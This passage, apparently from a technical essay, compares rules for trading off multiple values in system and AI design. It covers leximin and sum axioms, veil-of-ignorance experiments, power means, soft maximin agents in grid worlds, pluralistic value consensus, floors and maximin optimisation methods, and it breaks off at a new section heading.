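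The tax society, with its two scores, is enough to show how each proof works. We can treat equality and fairness as if they were two people and compare the product system, (0.71, 0.88), with the maximin system, (0.74, 0.74).

Hammond's condition implies that (0.72, 0.74) is at least as good as the product system, because the lower score has risen and the higher one has fallen without dropping below it. Strong Pareto implies that the maximin system is better than (0.72, 0.74), and therefore better than the product system.

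The argument for the sum starts by comparing the product system with an imaginary system at (0.74, 0.85). Subtracting 0.71 from both equality scores and 0.85 from both fairness scores leaves (0, 0.03) for the product system and (0.03, 0) for the imaginary one. These are equally good by anonymity, and because zero points do not matter, the original pairs of scores are equally good too. The imaginary system is better than the maximin system by strong Pareto, so the product system is as well.

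Both arguments use strong Pareto, and the general theorems also share anonymity. The disagreement is therefore about whether a gain for the worse-off outweighs any loss to the better-off or only the sizes of gains and losses count, and these two principles are incompatible.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also derived leximin without assuming Hammond's condition. They combined strong Pareto, anonymity and separability with the requirement that only the order of the scores matters, including comparisons between people. Only leximin and its mirror image, which starts with the best-off person, satisfy all of these conditions. Adding a very mild preference for equality rules out the mirror image.

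Giving up strong Pareto makes continuity possible. A rule that satisfies Hammond's condition, anonymity, continuity and the weaker requirement that an improvement for everyone counts as an improvement must be plain maximin. Under that rule, an improvement for anyone but the worst-off may not count, even if it harms no one. Without separability, a designer comparing two options also has to know the scores of people the choice doesn't affect.

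Losing continuity matters less in practice than it might seem. Leximin picks (0.5, 0.6) over (0.499, 1), but so does maximin, which is continuous. So even under a continuous rule, a difference too small to measure reliably can decide the choice. Giving up the strict transfer principle has a clearer drawback, since the sum treats (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) as equally good.

Dropping Hammond's condition lets a designer limit how much others lose for a small gain to the worst-off. For example, adding the square roots of non-negative scores satisfies the first five conditions in the table. The sum is about 1.26 for (0.10, 0.90) and about 0.68 for (0.11, 0.12), so this rule ranks the first pair higher, contrary to Hammond's condition. But the zero points now matter, so the designer needs comparable levels as well as comparable units.

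Anonymity is hard to give up when the scores belong to people, because without it some people would count for more than others. But a designer may want to give values unequal weights.

### From persons to values

Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism is that it ignores the *separateness of persons*. Someone may reasonably accept a painful treatment now for better health later, because the same person bears the pain and enjoys the benefit. If one person suffers so that another can benefit, the one who suffers is not compensated. Gains to other people therefore can't simply cancel each person's claim.

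Unlike people, equality and fairness have no claims of their own. A fall in the fairness score from 0.88 to 0.74 does not harm fairness itself. A designer who balances the two values is in some ways more like one person weighing several aims than like a society dividing benefits among its members. The separateness of persons is therefore an objection to trading one value for another only if the values stand in for different people.

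Rawls ranks different kinds of goods in a strict order and does not use maximin to settle conflicts between them. Once a society can secure the basic liberties, he does not allow it to give up any of them for greater wealth. Maximin applies to inequalities in economic and social advantages, after the basic liberties and fair opportunity are secure. Harsanyi rejects even this ordering. He argues that a poor country might be justified in curtailing some civil liberties if economic growth depended on it, and that moral philosophers should weigh the advantages in such cases instead of fixing a rigid priority.

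How far arguments about people apply to values depends on why the values matter. *Welfarism*, a term from Amartya Sen, is the view that only people's welfare counts in judging social states. *What is the general Welfare?* defends a version of this view and points out that people's preferences can include a concern for equity. A utilitarian sum can therefore reflect equality and fairness even if neither is counted as a separate value.

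If values matter only in this way, maximin across values can select a system that everyone likes less than an alternative. Suppose each citizen judges tax systems by a weighted sum of equality and fairness. Anyone who puts less than about 82% of the weight on equality prefers the product system to the maximin system. If every citizen weights equality below that level, choosing the maximin system violates the Pareto principle as applied to actual people, which is where the principle is hardest to deny.

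The arguments carry over better when each value belongs to a different group. Suppose 100 citizens care only about equality and 900 care only about fairness. The lowest score across values is then also the lowest score across people, so Rawls's argument for prioritizing the worst-off applies. Harsanyi's average weights each group by its size and gives 0.863 for the product system and 0.74 for the maximin system. Maximin gives the same answer whether 100 people care about equality or only one does.

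Some values may matter even if nobody's welfare depends on them. *What is the general Welfare?* cites a textbook by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz on horizontal equity, the principle that a government should treat people alike if they are alike in all relevant respects. The textbook distinguishes three ways to treat this principle: as a consequence of maximising welfare, as an independent principle to balance against welfare, and as a restriction on the policies a government may use. If it is only a consequence of maximising welfare, listing it separately risks counting the same concern twice. If it is a restriction, it removes candidates before the designer compares any scores. Maximin is suitable only if the principle is independent and must be balanced against welfare, and even then the designer needs a reason to give it the same standing as the other values.

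People are also easier to count than values. *What is the general Welfare?* describes a medical treatment that works better in some groups than in others. If it cures 80% of patients in one group and 40% in the other, giving it to half of each group cures 40% of the first and 20% of the second. Equalising the cure rates would require treating the second group at twice the rate of the first. Equity can therefore mean equal treatment or equal results, which conflict, and the designer decides whether to list one value or two. Overlapping values raise the opposite problem, because a loss that lowers two scores may be a single harm to the same people. Anonymity gives each entry on the list the same standing, so its fairness depends on how the list was drawn up.

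Without anonymity, Hammond's axioms no longer single out leximin. If continuity replaces anonymity, the argument for the sum still leads to a weighted sum, but the weights need not be equal. A designer who thinks that safety matters more than convenience can therefore give safety a larger weight.

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem also applies easily to values, with each value's alignment score taking the place of a person's utility. If the designer ranks lotteries among systems by expected utility, and is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same expected score on every value, the ranking must follow a weighted sum of the expected scores. Diamond objected that such a sum ignores the fairness of tossing a coin between two people. That objection is much weaker here, because values such as equality and fairness can hardly be owed a fair chance.

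The designer is assumed to be indifferent between a coin toss over (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a system that is certain to score (0.5, 0.5). This is unreasonable when values are useful only together. A coin toss between a safe drug that has no effect and an effective drug that is lethal is not equivalent to a moderately good drug. When values complement each other in this way, the designer has a reason to care about the lowest score in each outcome, and this reason does not depend on any analogy between values and persons. It is less clear that equality and fairness in a tax system complement each other to the same degree.

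### What people choose behind a veil

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began testing these predictions in the laboratory in the 1980s. They asked groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income before the students knew what they would earn. The main options were to maximise the lowest income (Rawls's principle), the average income (Harsanyi's), the average with a floor, or the average with a limit on the gap between highest and lowest. The experimenters then assigned each participant to an income class at random and paid them accordingly. More than three quarters of the groups chose the average with a floor, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

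In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the veil to the choice of a principle for an AI assistant. Across five online studies, they recruited 2,508 people and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting task with three computer-controlled bots presented as other people. The four players had fields of different quality, and the assistant could add to their harvests. Participants chose whether it should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping players in the better fields. One group knew their own field when they chose, while the other chose behind the veil, without knowing theirs.

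The table shows how much the veil increased the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds doubled, which is not the same as doubling the percentage.

| Study | People recruited | Design | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Task described in words and charts | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of the same task | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Game played in real time | 2.2 |
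| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only A and B | No significant effect |

The 95% confidence interval in the first study is wide (2.7 to 37.6), so the smaller effects in the two large preregistered studies are a better guide. When the principles had neutral labels, with no phrase about helping disadvantaged players, a bar chart of the harvests was not enough to produce the effect. This suggests that the effect depends partly on how the experimenters describe the principles.

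Weidinger and colleagues then randomly assigned participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain from the other principle, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their original choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest but would now gain from switching, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil and 33% of the others kept theirs. However, participants lost nothing by keeping their choice in a hypothetical round, so the result is weaker evidence of commitment than a second paid round would have been.

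The researchers also asked participants to explain their choices. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil by their measure, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. They conclude that the veil prompts people to think about fairness rather than merely making them cautious. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, and someone who has just decided to help the disadvantaged has an obvious reason to mention fairness. An earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, supports their conclusion more directly. Her participants gave the worst-off more priority behind a veil when the decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

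Most participants behind the veil in Weidinger and colleagues' studies chose to help the disadvantaged, but they had only two options. They could not choose a high total with a guaranteed minimum, the kind of compromise that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups usually preferred. Weidinger and colleagues recommend testing such options. All of these experiments also concern benefits to people rather than trade-offs between values. Someone who would protect the worst-off player in a harvesting game might still give up a little equality for a lot more fairness.

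## Rules between the minimum and the average

Most groups in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments chose a compromise over maximising either the minimum or the average. Designers choosing among systems have several such compromises. Leximin changes maximin only by breaking its ties. Power means and soft minimums have a parameter that adjusts the rule between the average and the minimum. A floor gives a value absolute priority up to a set level and none above it.

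### Leximin

Leximin compares two systems by their lowest scores, then by their second-lowest if the lowest are equal, and so on. It doesn't matter which values those scores belong to. A lexicographic rule instead ranks the values in advance and might, for instance, always compare systems on equality before fairness.

The published tax settings can produce a tie that shows why the refinement is useful. Suppose the designer adds privacy as a third value, scored as 1 − 2 × (probability of detection), and the product system is unavailable. Montes and Sierra report a 45% detection rate for both the fairness system and the maximin system, so both score 0.10 on privacy, which is each system's lowest score. The equality system's minimum is −0.28, so the other two tie for first place under maximin.

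Suppose a third, invented system scores 0.20 on equality, 0.15 on fairness and 0.10 on privacy. Maximin would accept it too, although the other two systems are far better on equality and fairness and no worse on privacy. Leximin compares the second-lowest scores and selects the maximin system, which has 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the fairness system and 0.15 for the invented one.

A leximin choice is always one of the maximin choices, so the refinement does not lower the minimum score. But exact ties are rare when the scores are estimates, and a designer may want to treat very close scores as equal. Ignoring differences below 0.03 can make the rankings inconsistent. Minimums of 0.70 and 0.72 would tie, as would 0.72 and 0.74, but 0.74 would beat 0.70. Sorting the scores into fixed bands avoids this. With bands 0.05 wide, starting at 0.70, the product and maximin systems have equal minimums,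 and the product system wins on its second-lowest score. But the edges of the bands are arbitrary, and moving them by 0.02 would separate the two minimums again.

### Power means

A power mean raises each score to an exponent ρ, averages the results and undoes the exponent:

M(ρ) = ((x₁^ρ + … + xₘ^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

With ρ = 1, this is the ordinary average. As ρ falls, low scores count for more, and as ρ goes to minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but near zero x^ρ is approximately 1 + ρ ln x, so the limit is the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the geometric mean. It ranks systems in the same order as the product of their scores. Economists call this product the Nash product, after John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

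Power means require positive scores when ρ is zero or negative, so the tax scores, which range from −1 to +1, have to be rescaled to range from 0 to 1. The simplest way is to add 1 to each score and halve the result. The product system then scores 0.855 on equality and 0.94 on fairness, and the maximin system scores 0.87 on both.

| Exponent ρ | Equality alone | Fairness alone | Product of both | Minimum of both |
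|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.668 | 0.883 | 0.898 | 0.870 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.592 | 0.879 | 0.896 | 0.870 |
| −1 | 0.526 | 0.875 | 0.895 | 0.870 |
| −10 | 0.386 | 0.845 | 0.887 | 0.870 |
| −100 | 0.363 | 0.806 | 0.861 | 0.870 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.360 | 0.800 | 0.855 | 0.870 |

The product system ranks first until ρ falls to about −38, though rounding in the published scores could put the true crossover between about −27 and −59. The equality system drops much sooner, losing 0.14 between ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, because its two scores are far apart. A mild exponent is enough to penalise a system that scores much lower on one value, but it takes an extreme one to separate two systems whose lowest scores are nearly equal.

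The effect of the exponent depends on the scale used to measure the values. The designer could instead measure each system's share of the attainable gain over the society without a policy. The product system then has shares of 0.61 and 0.97, the maximin system has 0.66 and 0.88, and the crossover is at an exponent of about −0.7. Two designers who both report using ρ = −5 could therefore choose different systems if they use different scales.

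The Nash product depends less on the scale than other power means do. Multiplying all the scores for one value by the same positive number multiplies every system's product by that number, so the ranking depends on where the zero points are set but not on the units. If the society without a policy sets the zero points, the product system's gains are 0.37 and 1.47, and the maximin system's are 0.40 and 1.33. Their products are 0.544 and 0.532, so the product system ranks slightly higher.

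### How negative an exponent reproduces maximin

A negative exponent also guarantees something about the lowest score. For ρ below zero,

lowest score ≤ M(ρ) ≤ lowest score × m^(1/|ρ|)

The maximin system's lowest score is d*, the best attainable minimum, so its power mean is at least d*. The system with the highest power mean must therefore also have a mean of at least d*. With m values and a negative exponent ρ, that system's lowest score is at least d* divided by m^(1/|ρ|). To guarantee a lowest score within 5% of d*, the designer needs an exponent of about −14 with two values, −32 with five and −59 with twenty.

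Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Should We Listen to More?* when a power rule selects exactly the same option as maximin. In their setting, a developer training a language model can afford human labels for only some comparisons between responses, and an AI simulator guesses how each person would judge the rest. Each person's score measures how accurately the resulting data represent that person's preferences. The developer chooses which labels to buy by maximising a weighted sum of (score + ε)^ρ / ρ across people, where ε is a fixed positive number.

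The theorem requires a finite set of possible allocations, positive weights that add up to one, and a single allocation with the highest minimum. Write m* for that minimum, m₂ for the highest minimum of any other allocation, and w for the smallest weight. The rule selects the max-min allocation, and no other, whenever

ρ < −ln(1/w) / ln((m* + ε) / (m₂ + ε))

When ρ is negative, maximising this welfare means minimising the weighted sum of (score + ε)^ρ. The max-min allocation's sum is at most (m* + ε)^ρ, because nobody scores below m*. In every other allocation, someone scores m₂ or less, and that person alone contributes at least w(m₂ + ε)^ρ. Below the threshold, this one contribution is larger than the max-min allocation's whole sum.

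Adding 1 to the tax scores and halving them gives the same ranking as setting ε = 1, so the formula applies to the table. With equal weights, it gives a threshold of about −39.9, close to the actual crossover. If the smaller weight is 0.1, the threshold is about −132. Unequal weights can therefore delay the switch to maximin but not prevent it.

The conditions exclude some ordinary design problems. The twelve tax parameters, for example, vary continuously, so some settings may have minimums arbitrarily close to the best one. In that case no gap separates m* from m₂ and the theorem gives no finite threshold, though the percentage guarantee still holds. Ding and colleagues also prove that, with equal weights and any fixed negative exponent, maximising their welfare measure maximises a guaranteed lower limit on the average score of the worst-off people, for instance the bottom tenth.

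### The soft minimum

The *soft minimum* uses an exponential instead of a power, so it also works with negative scores:

S(β) = −(1/β) ln((exp(−βa₁) + … + exp(−βaₘ)) / m)

As β goes to zero, this approaches the average, and as β grows, it approaches the minimum. It is never below the lowest score and never more than (ln m)/β above it. With β = 23 and two values, the chosen system's lowest score is therefore within about 0.03 of the best attainable. On the original tax scores, the maximin system ranks above the product system once β exceeds about 22.4.

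Adding the same constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the soft minimum doesn't require a zero with an absolute meaning. Like maximin, it requires levels to be comparable across values. When scores come in fixed steps, a large enough β gives the same ranking as leximin. With three values scored in hundredths, any β above about 110 is enough.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested rules of this kind on simulated agents. Their starting point was an earlier function called MORE, which adds up −exp(−x) over the objectives and so ranks options like a soft minimum with β = 1. Gains count for little under MORE, because no score, however high, can contribute more than zero. They therefore proposed a function with separate formulas for gains and losses, called SFELLA:

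f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is positive
f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

The agent adds up f over its objectives. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one objective then requires a gain of about 4.6 on another, and offsetting a loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594. Under MORE, if both objectives start at zero, no gain on one could offset a loss larger than about 0.69 on the other.

SFELLA is much milder when all the scores are positive. Summing ln(x + 1) ranks systems by the product of their (x + 1) terms, which gives the same order as the geometric mean of the rescaled tax scores, so it selects the product system in the tax table. A designer who adopts SFELLA because of the words "soft maximin" gets strong protection against negative scores, but above zero it is no closer to the minimum than the rule in the ρ = 0 row.

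### Soft maximin against a threshold

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an earlier thresholded rule from Peter Vamplew and others. The thresholded agent first tries to reach a set level on a safety objective, and only then maximises performance on its task. They tested both in four small grid worlds. In the first two, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one on the way, but the bottles break in only one of these worlds. In the third, called Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its path without trapping the box in a corner. In the fourth, it can take a short cut through doors, which it should close behind it.

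Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every test 100 times. They judged performance by a measure that was hidden from the agents and that penalized lasting side effects such as a broken bottle.

| Environment | SFELLA, while learning | Threshold, while learning | SFELLA, after learning | Threshold, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
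| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 43.64 | 43.63 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | 4.36 | 40.00 |

SFELLA did better during learning in three of the four environments, and in those three the two rules performed equally well by the end. The advantage was clearest in the breakable bottles environment. Early in training, random exploration led the thresholded agent to rate every way of finishing the task as too risky, so it sometimes stalled. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, so its agent kept making progress. When the researchers rounded the safety scores more and more coarsely, SFELLA's learning score in this environment fell from 6.61 to 1.39, which supports their view that the smooth curve produced the advantage.

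In Sokoban, the thresholded agent learned the safe solution and SFELLA mostly did not. An agent trained on a plain sum of the objectives scored −4. SFELLA averaged 4.36, so if every run ended with either −4 or 40, about 19% of them reached the safe solution.

The failure in Sokoban depended on the size of the rewards. Multiplying the safety rewards by 10 raised SFELLA's score to 40, level with the thresholded rule. But dividing them by 10 in the breakable-bottles task cut SFELLA's final score from 36 to about 16, while the thresholded rule and the plain sum each scored nearly 28.

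Smith and colleagues expected SFELLA to cope better than a threshold with such changes of scale, but their results were mixed. When they rescaled the safety rewards, SFELLA learned significantly better in 5 of 16 cases according to their text, or 6 according to their table, and did worse in 2 according to both. When they rescaled the task rewards, it did better in 10 cases and worse in 5, according to the table. They had designed the function for scores mostly between −3 and 3, but the environments produced much larger numbers. They suggest calibrating each objective's scale in future work, though a designer would then again face the choice of units they might have hoped to avoid.

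A further experiment compared SFELLA with MORE in a world where an agent collects food, drink and gold. Gold never runs down, but collecting it uses up food and drink. When a visit to the gold tile gave sixteen times as much reward as a visit to the food tile, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile, and the MORE agent about 40. Beyond a certain point, the MORE agent visited the gold tile less often as gold became more valuable. Whether this is a fault depends on whether more gold matters once the agent has plenty.

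With dozens of objectives, any rule close to the minimum may lead the agent to do nothing, because every available action may make at least one objective worse. Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a human when the non-linear rule blocks the action with the highest plain sum across objectives and no other plan is usable.

### The same dial for people who disagree

The people whom a system affects may disagree about the values themselves. In that case, the designer may need to combine their views before scoring any candidate. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, use a single exponent p to move from a consensus that suits the majority to one that makes room for the most distant member. If Tᵢ is person i's list of judgements, wᵢ that person's weight and T the consensus, they choose T to minimise

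(Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ |Tᵢ[j] − T[j]|^p)^(1/p)

Minimising this expression for a given p is a standard problem called ℓp-regression. On a single question with equal weights, p = 1 gives the median, p = 2 gives the mean, and p = infinity gives the point halfway between the two extremes. The paper calls the p = 1 consensus utilitarian and the p = infinity consensus egalitarian. Raising p moves the result towards the egalitarian end, whereas ρ has to be lowered to do the same, because this formula adds up disagreements to be minimised rather than benefits to be maximised.

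They applied the method to 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. They measured each country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness by the share of people who consider religion important, which ran from 22% in Czechia to 94% in Georgia. They also estimated from the survey how religious and non-religious citizens judged adoption by homosexual couples and divorce, on a scale from −1 to +1. The table shows the consensus with equal weights and with weights based on population. Its middle row uses the exponent whose consensus is equally far from the two ends. The last two columns give the judgement of adoption from the standpoint of permissiveness.

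| Exponent p | Preference for religiosity, equal weights | Preference for religiosity, by population | Adoption, equal weights | Adoption, by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | −0.054 | 0.187 |
| Transition point | 0.543 | 0.512 | −0.029 | 0.053 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.077 | −0.077 |

With population weights, raising p changes the consensus from favouring permissiveness to favouring religiosity, and from approving of adoption to disapproving of it. When p is infinite, the weights no longer matter, so Germany and Iceland count equally.

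The preference of 0.580 is the midpoint between Czechia and Georgia, and the other 32 countries have no effect on it. Without Georgia, the midpoint would fall to 0.545. A consensus that protects the most distant member is therefore sensitive to one unusual or badly measured entry.

The results at infinity also contain a tie like those that leximin resolves. The largest disagreement concerns adoption, so the figure for divorce can vary somewhat. From the standpoint of permissiveness, the method gives 0.234 for divorce, which is 0.684 away from Armenia's judgement of −0.45. A figure of 0.155 would reduce the largest disagreement on divorce to 0.605 without increasing the largest disagreement overall.

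Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to plot how far the consensus lies from each end as p changes before choosing p. The effect of a given p depends on the data. With population weights, p = 2.5 puts the consensus closer to the egalitarian end for judgements of actions, but slightly closer to the utilitarian end for preferences between values.

In a second paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) extended the method to residents of a Dutch municipality. Each resident had divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained the choice in writing. The researchers used both the points and the explanations to rank five values for each person, including cost-effectiveness and the preservation of nature. In their worked example, one resident gave 30, 40, 10 and 20 points to the first four policies. Each value's score was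 the sum of the points given to the policies relevant to it. The five scores were 100, 90, 80, 80 and 70, and a written comment could break the tie.

This method protects the people whose views are furthest from the consensus, but they may not be the people the chosen system serves worst. A small minority with extreme preferences might live comfortably under a policy it dislikes, while the policy harms people with moderate views.

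### Floors followed by an average

With a floor, the designer first removes every system that scores below it on any value, then picks the remaining system with the highest weighted sum. This separates two decisions that an exponent combines: how much of each value is enough, and how to choose among the systems that provide it. In the tax society, a floor of 0.70 on both values leaves the product and maximin systems, and equal weights select the product system. A floor of 0.72 leaves only the maximin system. No published system meets a floor of 0.75, so the designer would have to run a maximin search to find out whether any setting could.

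Each value can have its own floor in its own units. A legislature could require a Gini index of at most 0.15 and at least 85% of evaders in the poorest fifth without deciding whether the two requirements are equally strict. The first stage therefore avoids comparing levels across values, which maximin requires. The weighted sum in the second stage still needs comparable units, but by then every remaining system is acceptable on every value.

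A floor is simple, but a tiny difference in score can decide whether a system passes. A system that scores 0.69 on equality and 1.00 on fairness fails a floor of 0.70, even though its mean of 0.845 is well above that of any published system. A strict cutoff is reasonable where a real limit exists, such as a legal maximum or a toxic dose, but harder to justify where a small shortfall does only a little more harm. Noise in the scores makes the problem worse, because a system whose true score is exactly at the floor would fail about half of all tests.

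Weights can sometimes replace the floors. Ding and colleagues show that maximising the plain average can leave one group far below its floor, even when the budget could meet every floor. They also prove that if the floors on the groups' average scores can all be met at once, there are positive weights for which at least one allocation that meets them is optimal. Their proof concerns a problem in which each human label improves only one person's score, and the result does not extend to every set of candidates. If three systems score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two values, only the third meets a floor of 0.4 on both, and no weights select it.

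The Multi-Human-Value Alignment Palette (2025), a method for language models, also lets the user set a target level for each value. It then looks for the model that stays closest to the original while meeting the targets on average, rather than the one with the highest average score. The solution uses a weighted sum of rewards, and the targets determine the weights, so the user doesn't have to guess them.

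### Choosing and defending the setting

A designer who uses a power mean can derive the exponent from a judgement about exchange. If one value stands at x and a better-served one at y, a small loss on the lower value takes

(y / x)^(1 − ρ)

times as large a gain on the higher one to offset it. Suppose the designer decides that when one value stands at half the level of another, a unit of the lower is worth four units of the higher. Then 2^(1 − ρ) = 4, so ρ = −1. An answer of two units gives ρ = 0, and eight gives ρ = −2.

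The rate an exponent sets depends on how far apart the scores are, so it helps to check more than one gap. The maximin system draws level with the product system at an exponent of −38.4, which sets a rate of about 10 to 1 when the original tax scores are 0.64 and 0.74. A designer might accept that rate, but the same exponent sets a rate of about 700 billion to 1 when one rescaled score is half the other. A designer who finds the second rate absurd should not defend the maximin system with a power mean on this scale.

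A floor needs instead a reason why that level matters regardless of which candidates are available. The reason might be a legal requirement, the level at which serious harm begins, or a promise that people will be no worse off than they are now. It also helps to fix the floor before seeing the scores, because in the tax society anyone who knows the table can choose the winner by moving the floor from 0.70 to 0.72. That move corresponds to a change of 0.01 in the Gini index, and few arguments about equality are precise enough to justify it.

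Smith and colleagues argue against thresholds where nobody can name the right level in advance, or where concern for a value should fade gradually, but they accept that a threshold is probably best when a minimum level of safety is essential and performance is optional. A designer can combine thresholds with a mild power mean by setting floors where a level has a clear meaning and applying the mean above them. In the tax society, a floor of 0.60 on each value followed by a geometric mean selects the product system.

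Whatever rule the designer uses, they should also publish which system would be chosen under nearby settings. On the rescaled tax scores, the product system is chosen at every exponent from 1 down to about −38, and under every common floor up to 0.71 followed by an equal-weights average. Justifying the maximin system therefore requires almost complete priority for the worst-served value, a floor between 0.71 and 0.74, or a different scale. The change of scale is the easiest to defend, because it is reasonable to measure each value by its share of the attainable gain, and on that scale a moderate exponent such as −1 already favours the maximin system.

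## Computing a system that maximises the minimum

The minimum is awkward to maximise over all the possible settings of the twelve tax parameters. Many standard search methods rely on slopes, and the slope of the minimum jumps wherever a different value becomes the lowest.

### Raising a common lower limit

The usual remedy adds one variable, t, and replaces the minimum with a list of constraints:

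maximise t
subject to aᵢ(x) ≥ t for every value i

For any system x, the largest t that satisfies the constraints is the lowest score of x. Maximising t over both x and t therefore gives the maximin system, and the function being maximised no longer has a kink.

The problem is easiest when the scores and the limits on the designer's variables are all linear. It is then a linear programme, which standard software solves exactly even with thousands of variables. The next easiest case is a concave programme, in which the allowed settings form a convex set and each score is concave, meaning that a mixture of two settings scores at least as well as the same mixture of their scores. Suppose the designer spends a share s of a budget on one value, which scores √s, and the rest on another, which scores 1 − s. Both scores are concave, and the lower of the two, t, is highest where they are equal, at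 s ≈ 0.38 and t ≈ 0.62. In a concave programme, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Without concavity, a solver may stop at such a solution even though a better one exists.

Choosing a lottery is always a linear programme, however complicated the systems are, because expected scores are linear in the probabilities. Suppose the designer has run only the first three tax searches. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of the equality, fairness and product systems:

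maximise t subject to
0.95p + 0.60q + 0.71r ≥ t
−0.28p + 0.93q + 0.88r ≥ t
p + q + r = 1, with none of them negative

The product system needs more equality, which the equality system supplies best, so we can try q = 0 and make both constraints exact. Then 0.71 + 0.24p = 0.88 − 1.16p, which gives p ≈ 0.121 and t ≈ 0.739. To check that no other lottery does better, multiply the first constraint by 0.829 and the second by 0.171, then add them:

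t ≤ 0.739p + 0.657q + 0.739r

The right-hand side can't exceed 0.739, so the lottery is optimal. The two multipliers are the least favourable weights, and most solvers report them along with the solution.

A designer who rejects lotteries can require each probability to be 0 or 1. With a short list of systems, this means comparing their minimums. When a system consists of many yes-or-no decisions, the problem becomes an integer programme, which can take far longer to solve than a linear one.

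Leximin requires solving several programmes in sequence. After finding t, the highest attainable minimum, the designer identifies the values that cannot rise above t without pushing another below it, fixes them at t and maximises the lowest of the rest. In Grand-Clément's example with two models, the first programme gives t = 1, and the designer fixes the return under the first model at 1. The second programme raises the return under the other model to 2. This procedure can fail when the set of attainable scores is not convex. If the only candidates score (0.5, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.5), then t is 0.5, but either value can rise above 0.5 while the other stays at 0.5, so the designer has no value to fix.

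### Shifting weight towards the worst-served value

Some problems are too large to write out as a programme, but the designer may still have a good method for maximising a weighted sum. The reweighting method applies it repeatedly:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Find the system with the highest weighted sum.
3. Multiply each value's weight by exp(−η × the system's score on that value), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
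4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then draw one of the systems found by lottery, giving each a probability equal to its share of the rounds.

The positive number η sets the step size. A value's weight shrinks less when its score is low than when it is high, so weight moves towards the worst-served value. The table shows eight rounds on the four published tax systems with η = 2. The last two columns show the average scores of all the systems chosen so far.

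| Round | Weight on equality | System chosen | Its lowest score | Average equality | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Product of both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.58 | Product of both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.66 | Product of both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.73 | Product of both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.80 | Product of both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.85 | Equality alone | −0.28 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
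| 7 | 0.32 | Product of both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.40 | Product of both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.735 |

A designer who stopped after round 6 and adopted the last system found would get the equality system, the worst of the four for maximin. The average at that point has a minimum of 0.69, which rises to 0.735 two rounds later. In round 14 the method selects the equality system again, while the average still has a minimum of 0.71. The published maximin system is always on the list, but the method never selects it in these rounds because the weights jump over the narrow range in which it wins.

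The average does well for two reasons. Let v be the highest minimum that any lottery can reach. No weights can push the best weighted sum below v, so the system chosen in each round has a weighted sum of at least v. Meanwhile, the weights follow whichever value has the lowest running total, so the average of those weighted sums can't stay far above the lowest average score. For scores between −1 and +1 and m values, a standard bound after T rounds is

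lowest average score ≥ v − (ln m)/(ηT) − η/2

With the best choice of η, the shortfall is at most √(2 ln m / T). Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 takes about 14,000 rounds with two values and 60,000 with twenty, so the number of rounds depends much more on the accuracy required than on the number of values. The bound is pessimistic, guaranteeing only −0.30 for the eight rounds in the table. If the method used in step 2 misses the best weighted sum by some amount in each round, the guarantee drops by the same amount.

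Averaging systems here means drawing one of them at random. A designer who instead averaged the twelve tax parameters of the chosen systems would get a new system with unknown scores. If every score were a concave function of the parameters, the new system would do at least as well as the lottery, but nothing suggests that the scores are concave in the tax society.

Researchers in the theory of learning in games study whether the last round can do as well as the average. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) offers a way to turn results about the average into results about the last round, and *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) distinguishes the last round from the best round and from a random one. In such games, a player can choose a lottery over actions in a single round. The method above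 selects one system per round, so its last choice is never a lottery, whatever the step size.

### Learning a policy for several rewards

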